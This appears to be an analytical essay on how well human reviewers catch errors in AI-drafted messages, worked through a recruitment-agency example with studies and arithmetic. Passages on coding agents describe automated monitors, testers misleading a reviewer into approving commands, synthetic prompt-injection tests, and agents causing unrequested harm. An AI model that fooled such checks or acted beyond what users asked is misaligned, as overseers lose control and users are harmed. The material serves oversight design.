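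Neither line of research used emails, and reading a rejection email is different from scanning a picture. But the programmers' results are a hint that something similar happens with AI output. Dissanayake and colleagues gave them some tasks with silent defects and others in which the agent's code visibly failed its checks. The programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. It looks as if a visible failure makes people more careful, but only until they see a correct result.

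A much larger test supports the same conclusion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and put a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission request in each session. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

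An automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so they were not especially hard to recognise. But the testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a file would have done them no harm. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and doesn't show how one person's performance changed as she tired. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, since it published the results to explain why it was replacing approval requests with the automatic check.

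| Task | Source | How common the errors were | Share that reviewers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | PcMED Project | 4 of 18 drafts | About 33% |
| Computer code | Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% |
| Dangerous commands | Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |

The order of the results fits the theory, since reviewers did worst where errors were rarest. But the three experiments also differed in their people, tasks and stakes, so they can't prove it. A proper test would give similar reviewers the same faulty emails and vary only the number of correct emails mixed in with them.

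### Approval in real use

Companies seldom know how many errors their reviewers miss, because nobody has marked the errors in advance. They do know how often reviewers approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive, but that rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they read. Only one of the recruiter's 200 emails contains an error, so she would approve 99.5% of them if she checked perfectly and 100% if she read none.

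In a more telling comparison from Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Evidently they can disagree with the system when it asks what they want and gives them something to think about. But 39% is not the rate at which users catch errors, because a user may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste or because it made her realise that she wanted something else. Most single commands are also harmless, so users have less reason to reject them.

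Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either turned off an agent's permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which the agent uses to run programs and change files. An organisation that relies on staff approval should find out how many of its staff have turned these requests off.

The time spent on each case can be more informative than the approval rate. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims where the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was a way to pay doctors faster for routine procedures.

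Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors did not examine each case. It doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. If the software's rule was sound, most refusals may have been correct, and approving those unread harmed nobody. But any mistakes the software made would have gone through, because the signature added no check. The software also sorted cases by a rule, so this is evidence about mass approval in general, not about AI drafts.

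Lawyers have a stronger reason to check, because they answer to the court for what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented six court decisions. A colleague signed the filing that cited them without checking them. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the lawyer, the colleague and their firm $5,000. Similar incidents followed in many countries, and by the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions dealing with invented material.

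Checking whether a court decision exists takes a few minutes in a legal database, so difficulty can't explain these failures. Ignorance of the risk can't explain them either, at least since the New York case made headlines. The collection can't provide a detection rate, because it contains only the filings in which someone noticed the problem. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked properly, or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

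In *Mata v. Avianca*, the error was found by opposing lawyers, who have a motive to check and don't share the author's assumptions. A rejected applicant also has a motive, but she sees only a polite email, not the ranking or the misread degree behind it. So the agency can't rely on her to find errors its recruiter missed.

An older figure from practice is more encouraging. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, so they presumably caught the error in the rest. They could look at the trace itself and were trained to read it. The errors they missed led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of the cases.

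### When people and AI do better together

Some combinations of people and AI outperform either alone. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In one experiment, people alone classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so adding a person made the result worse.

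On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. They tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who know a subject well can tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. Working together also went relatively better for creating content than for making decisions, although few experiments covered creative work.

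A trial with 50 American doctors fits this pattern. Doctors who could use a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and the rest scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with the model often failed to benefit from its good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

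Later results are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' work on patient care, and other research suggesting larger gains when doctors are trained in AI or the tool is part of a collaborative workflow. Training evidently isn't enough by itself, because the 44 doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

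For the agency, these results suggest that the recruiter's review will help most where she knows something that the system doesn't. She may recognise a degree because she has placed graduates of that university before, and so improve on the system's ranking. But if she has never heard of the university and sees only the system's summary, she has little to add and may replace a correct ranking with her own prejudice, as some of the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study did.

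Detection rates can also change. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after the researchers showed them how their solutions had really performed. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since every participant received the feedback and there was no comparison group without it.

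## How should review be arranged when attention is limited?

An organisation with more drafts than its reviewers can check carefully should reserve them for messages that could do serious harm, and limit what its AI system can send in the rest. It should also plant test errors, because otherwise it can't know how many real errors its reviewers miss. Nobody seems to have tested most of the available remedies on email, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and experiments with other tasks.

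### The arithmetic of one reviewer

Suppose the recruitment agency has grown and its system now writes 600 drafts a day. The number of faulty messages that go out depends on the number of drafts (N), the share of them that are faulty (e) and the detection rate (d):

```
faulty messages sent = N × e × (1 − d)
```

In an invented example, a system writes 600 drafts a day, 2% of them are faulty, and the recruiter catches 60% of the faulty ones. Of the 12 faulty drafts written each day, an average of 4.8 are sent. The 60% rate is optimistic, because the doctors who reviewed replies to patients caught only about a third of the errors. At that rate, 8 faulty messages would be sent each day.

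With six hours for review, the recruiter has 36 seconds per draft, which is enough to read the email but not the application. If she reviews only the 60 most sensitive drafts, she has six minutes for each. The table assumes that the extra time raises her detection rate to 80% and that, except where noted, faults are equally common in sensitive and routine mail.

| Arrangement | Faulty sensitive messages sent per day | Faulty routine messages sent per day |
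|---|---|---|
| She reads all 600 drafts | 0.48 | 4.32 |
| She reads the 60 sensitive drafts | 0.24 | 10.8 |
| She reads the 60 sensitive drafts, and fixed templates cut routine faults to 0.2% | 0.24 | 1.08 |

Reading fewer drafts halves the number of faulty sensitive messages, but without templates more than twice as many faulty messages go out overall. The agency prevents 0.24 sensitive errors a day and lets through 6.48 more routine ones, so the change is worthwhile only if a sensitive error does at least 27 times as much harm as a routine one. That is plausible if a sensitive error loses an applicant a job and a routine one gives her the wrong room number. With templates, the agency sends fewer faulty sensitive messages and fewer faulty messages overall than it did when it read every draft.

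The 80% figure is the weakest assumption here. Six minutes help only if the recruiter can check the draft against something, such as the original CV.

An agency that wants a person to read every draft can work out how many reviewers it needs. If a proper review takes three minutes, 600 drafts a day require 30 hours of review, or five people reviewing for six hours each. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI systems that build and test software. If a competent reviewer needs more time than the process allows, the action should not go in an approval queue, and the organisation should instead set limits within which the system may act alone.

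### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer who also catches 60% of the faults would cut the number of faulty messages from 4.8 a day to 1.92, but only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. If both miss the same errors, the number stays at 4.8. Two recruiters who read the same summary, with a wrong entry for the applicant's degree, will probably both miss the mistake. They may also rely on each other and read less carefully. If each catches only 40% of the faults, the agency pays for two reviews and still sends 4.32 faulty messages a day, even if the misses are independent.

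Human reviewers can miss many of the same dangerous commands as an automatic check, as an experiment by Anthropic shows. Anthropic reports that its automatic check let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and that the human testers refused 6 of those 116. If the misses had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding human review raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

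AI reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, though less so when they come from different companies. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems or configurations review them. The best caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. If their misses had been independent, eleven reviewers that good would almost certainly have caught all 100. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, so an agency may gain very little by asking its system to check its own draft again.

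In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes two ways to arrange a double check. In a sequential check, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. In a parallel check, each person judges the case without knowing the other's decision, so the first judgement can't influence the second. The agency would gain most from a parallel check in which one of the two people knows foreign qualifications and reads the original certificates.

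In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS recommends a second independent reviewer for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Doing this for 600 drafts would take a lot of reviewers' time. The EDPS also recommends a procedure for settling disagreements and a record of how often they occur. If two reviewers never disagree, both may be excellent, or the second may be copying the first.

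### What a sample shows

Reading a random sample takes much less time than reading everything, and it can show the agency how well its system is working. If 2% of messages are faulty, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the reviewer recognises only 60% of the faulty messages they read, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 70%.

A sample with no faults does not show that the remaining messages are sound. If 3% of messages were faulty, or 18 a day, about one sample in twenty would still contain no faulty messages. Rarer faults are harder to find. If a misread degree spoils one message in 200, a sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of including that fault.

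Sampling can't protect the individual recipient. If the agency reads 100 of the day's 600 messages after sending them, it checks those 100 too late and the other 500 not at all. The EDPS adds that an error may mainly affect one group of people, whose cases a small sample can easily miss. It therefore recommends drawing samples from different groups, checking more of the high-risk and low-confidence cases, using the findings to improve the system and the training, and being open about the method.

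The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample of decision logs as an example, but the size of the sample matters more than the percentage. If 2% of messages contain a fault, a 10% sample of 50 messages is 5 messages, with only a 10% chance of including a faulty one. A 10% sample of 5,000 is 500 messages, which will almost certainly include several. The agency could review a random sample as well as every rejection of an applicant whose qualification the system couldn't match. The random sample is needed because a targeted one finds only the kinds of fault that somebody expected.

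A sample also helps more when the agency acts on it quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the delay in three parts: from an AI agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. If a wrong rejection goes out on Monday, turns up in Friday's sample and leads to a phone call the following Tuesday, the applicant has waited eight days.

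### Keeping a reviewer alert

Asking the recruiter to judge the application before she sees the ranking is meant to stop the ranking from shaping her opinion. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. They followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when the advice simply came with an explanation. But they least liked the designs that worked best, which may explain why few products use them.

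Even without such a design, reviewers may start judging every case themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants were supposed to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results. They then proposed focusing on critical cases, such as unusual answers, tests with zero or full marks, and students who had failed because the AI gave them too few points. The agency could likewise reserve independent judgements for narrow misses and for applicants whose rank depends heavily on one extracted fact.

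Reviewers who rarely meet a fault stop expecting one, and planted errors are a way to address this. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether she caught them. In laboratory search experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets once these became rare again. Several other attempts to make people more careful had failed.

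If the agency added 12 faulty test drafts to the 600, the share of faulty drafts would rise from 2% to almost 4%, and reading the tests would take the recruiter about seven minutes a day. The tests would have to resemble the system's real mistakes. A rejection that begins with the wrong name is easy to spot, and a recruiter who catches it could still miss a misread degree.

Planted drafts also carry a risk because they contain deliberate errors, which AESIA wants kept out of live use. The EDPS accepts such errors if they don't harm individuals or the reviewers' performance. To meet that condition, each planted draft could carry a test label that the reviewer can't see, and the release service could refuse to send any draft with that label. The draft could also use an invented applicant's name and an address that doesn't work.

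Limits on workload are the most obvious remedy, and the evidence that people need them is fairly good. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the company's experiment, testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. The EDPS recommends a maximum quota per shift, no other tasks during review and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. It does not specify the quota, and a number from an experiment with software commands wouldn't apply to job applications. The agency can set its own by checking when in the day its recruiters start to miss planted errors.

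Rotating reviewers between tasks is supposed to prevent habituation. The evidence for this is weaker, and rotation takes reviewers away from work they know well. A recruiter who has spent months on engineering vacancies, for example, knows which foreign degrees are good. A short break or a different kind of work in the afternoon may give most of the benefit without losing that knowledge. The EDPS and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* both recommend testing reviewers without the system from time to time, since a reviewer who can no longer assess an application unaided has little basis for questioning the system's ranking.

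Requiring a written reason makes the reviewer answerable for the decision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors if the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, though the study did not test written reasons. The EDPS suggests that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output. If they don't have to explain approvals too, agreeing with the machine is quicker. The agency should ask for a reason whether reviewers approve or reject an output, or only when they approve a recommended rejection.

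Explanations from the system can help or mislead. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression. Their accuracy fell significantly when they were given incorrect recommendations with short, easily understood explanations. It also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right.

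These findings probably differ because some explanations make an answer easier to check, while others only make it easier to believe. A recruiter has nothing to compare with a reason such as "insufficient qualifications", but can compare an extracted fact with the CV shown beside it. A clearer display still doesn't guarantee better review, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

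### Automated checkers

A separate AI system can check every draft without fatigue. It can either flag suspicious drafts for a person or release those it considers safe. Flagging is safer, although a recruiter may read unflagged drafts less carefully. A checker that releases drafts replaces the person, so using one for the agency's rejections would not satisfy Anthropic's terms. It would also not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR unless an exception applies.

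The best published figures come from coding, where OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced many approval requests with automatic review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The coding agent works inside a restricted environment, and a separate agent reviews any action that would cross its boundary. In the paper's illustration, the coding agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need review. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses 7. The coding agent finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stops to ask a person after the other 3. With manual approval, it would have interrupted someone 720 times.

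Anthropic strengthened its checker after having the evaluation company Apollo Research attack it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old one had caught.

| Source | What the checker had to find | Share it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands swapped into coding sessions | 89% |
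| Anthropic | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 93% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic cases of an agent going too far | 90.3% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic prompt injections of three serious kinds | 99.3% |
| Litvak | Errors planted in psychology papers | 30% to 71%, depending on the system |

The checkers did best where the danger was visible in the action, such as uploading a secret file. A mistaken rejection email is more like an error in a research paper, because the email looks normal and the fault is in the information it relies on. The difference may have other causes, including the models used. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, and newer models may do better. OpenAI and Anthropic were also testing their own products.

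In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. An email refusing benefits can likewise be accurate in every sentence but leave out the deadline for appeal, which can cause the claimant to miss her chance to appeal. Ordinary software can check for such omissions if someone has listed what each kind of email must contain.

A checker can only find what it has access to. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which one AI model reviewed financial drafts written by another, some with a single wrong figure. The reviewing model caught a third of the wrong figures when it could look up one line of the company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. The test is not direct evidence about people, but it suggests that even a capable checker will not find the misread degree if it sees only the rejection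 email. The agency would have to give the checker the CV, which exposes it to hidden instructions from applicants. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

False alarms use up the attention that the checker was meant to save. Litvak did not measure them. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the comments that matched no planted error were correct.

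Suppose a checker flags 90% of the agency's faulty drafts and, wrongly, 10% of the sound ones. The recruiter then reviews about 70 drafts a day, 11 of them faulty, with about five minutes for each. The checker releases the other 530, including 1.2 faulty ones. If the recruiter still catches only 60% of the faults she sees, 5.5 faulty messages go out each day, more than the 4.8 without a checker. If the extra time raises her detection rate to 80%, the number falls to 3.4. She has to catch more than two thirds for the checker to reduce the number of faulty messages sent. That seems achievable, since about one in six of the drafts she sees is now faulty and she has reason to expect errors.

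### Twelve optimistic assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed. The two about the technology are that a system will only encounter conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will refer unusual cases to a person. The agency's parser, however, recorded an unfamiliar degree as a school certificate instead of referring it to a person.

Seven assumptions concern how people and systems interact. Organisations tend to believe that a recommendation does not affect the reviewer's judgement, that a decision is not automated if someone supervises it, and that the supervisor has the authority and the practical means to override it. They also expect people and machines to do better together, explanations to improve oversight, and oversight to make up for a poor system. The remaining three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are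 able to do it and have suitable intentions.

Several obstacles to effective review can occur together, as they did in Poland's employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed automated debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review because their targets were based on the number of notices processed. Longer training would have done little to help while those targets stayed the same.

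The EDPS's measures are meant to address these failures. Reviewers need enough time and the freedom to override the system without fearing for their jobs. Training should include real examples of the system's mistakes. Outside auditors should examine both how the system performs and how people use it, including whether they merely follow its recommendations. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says only that this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was.

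It also presents a broader approach called "institutionalised distrust", which Laux proposed in 2023. The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because courts, elections and a free press assume that officials may fail or abuse their power. Laux applies this to the people who oversee AI, through six principles:

- The organisation justifies in writing why it uses the system and what it expects from it.
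- Overseers serve for limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation.
- Several people or bodies share the decisions.
- Each overseer has a narrow mandate.
- People affected by a decision can challenge it in court.
- The organisation discloses how its oversight works, including the results of any tests.

A small agency could not follow all of this, but it could publish its reviewers' detection rate or ask another firm's recruiter to check a sample twice a year. Laux acknowledges that distrust would not remove all risk from AI systems. The EDPS adds that the approach may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues gives some reason for that worry, because its participants put the company's interests first. Most of the EDPS's measures are sensible inferences from past failures, but it offers little evidence of how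 much each one improves detection.

### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check human oversight. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the recruiter has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is easy, but the recruiter could meet every requirement and still miss most errors. An empirical test would have her review drafts with known faults and count how many she catches. This measures the ability that matters, but it takes time and expertise, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it, for instance whether to do so after each update to the system.

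They suggest combining the two, using an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. The EDPS's checklist doesn't remove that problem. It is a self-assessment tool, and the EDPS says nobody should use it as a formal compliance test.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* pairs each condition for effective review with a measure. An organisation can measure competence by the share of planted faults that a reviewer catches unaided, time by comparing the median review time with the time available, and vigilance by tracking the catch rate over months. The paper also states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. At a 2% error rate, that conclusion is fair after 600 drafts, when 12 faults are expected,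 but too hasty after 100, when there is a 13% chance that none was faulty.

Small tests can mislead in the same way. If the recruiter catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planting 12 errors a day for 20 working days would narrow this to about six percentage points either side of the result. A small company could manage this, at least for factual errors. When reasonable people disagree about who deserved the interview, there are no agreed answers to score the test against, as Langer and colleagues point out for fairness.

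The agency should test the whole process as well as the recruiter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes planting flaws across all of an AI agent's activity and counting those that neither automatic monitors nor people notice. It reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. At that rate, measuring a reviewer's skill gives almost no indication of how many faults get through. The agency's test would include drafts that its routing rules wrongly treat as routine.

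Even good test results may not hold in ordinary work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on oversight consists largely of theory and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, so researchers know little about what overseers do at work.

### A person, proof or automatic limits

One side of the debate wants a person to review every sensitive message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes a general case for human supervision. Agents can make serious or irreversible mistakes, and their developers can't list every possible failure in advance, so someone has to judge the agents' actions while they work. Even a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors spares some applicants a wrong decision. But the paper also argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't catch errors reliably, which is a reason not to rely on a glance at the finished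 email.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and finds two flaws. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect, and the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms by creating a false sense of security. Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

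The false sense of security can do measurable harm. Suppose the recruitment agency would normally insist on a system with an error rate of 1.5%, but accepts one with 4% because a recruiter will check the drafts. If the recruiter catches 60% of the faulty messages, an average of 9.6 out of every 600 messages still go out with a fault, compared with 9 from the better system without any review.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims of polluting companies. It advises readers to ask what effect the person has and whether anyone has shown it. These questions are useful to a company buying recruitment software, because a supplier that has tested its approval screen should be able to give a detection rate.

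Green's position faces some fair objections. Tests cost money, and a small agency has no psychologists to run them. Green wrote about governments, which answer to voters, and a private recruiter has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval. The proposal also needs a threshold, since "works" could mean catching 50% of errors or 95%. The alternative to an AI system with imperfect review is often a tired person working without AI, whose error rate nobody has measured either.

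The third option is to rely on stricter automatic limits and review afterwards. The best evidence for it comes from the coding results, where an automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also examined flagged sessions from real use. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

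For email, this option works well against wrong addresses, invented refunds and mass mailings, which software can detect. It works badly against a mistaken rejection, which breaks no rule that software could enforce and which the applicant has already read by the time sampling finds it. Messages that decide something important about a person therefore seem to need both a reviewer and proof that the review works. If tests show that the recruiter catches one planted error in ten, removing her would not fix the system's errors, so the agency should give her fewer drafts and better evidence, or stop using the system for rejections.

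### Who takes the blame

Reviewers can end up being held responsible for systems they don't control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator protects the technology by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours.

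Green argues that oversight policies encourage this, because they let agencies and their suppliers escape responsibility for the harm an algorithm does. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's remark that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. An employer that sets such a schedule roughly determines how many errors will get through, whoever signs the approvals. At 36 seconds a draft, the agency can expect the recruiter to approve almost five faulty messages a day if she does her job as well as the example assumes.

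The EDPS wants failures to lead to an investigation of their causes instead of a search for a scapegoat. After the mistaken rejection, the agency would ask why the parser misread the degree, why no warning appeared, how many drafts the recruiter had that day and whether the screen showed her the CV. It would also look at her conduct, since a reviewer who had plenty of time but approved drafts without opening them bears some responsibility.

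The EDPS also recommends that operators have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system if they suspect a wider fault, without risking reprisals. The recruiter would need this authority if she found a second misread degree with 400 drafts still in the queue and a client waiting for the shortlist.
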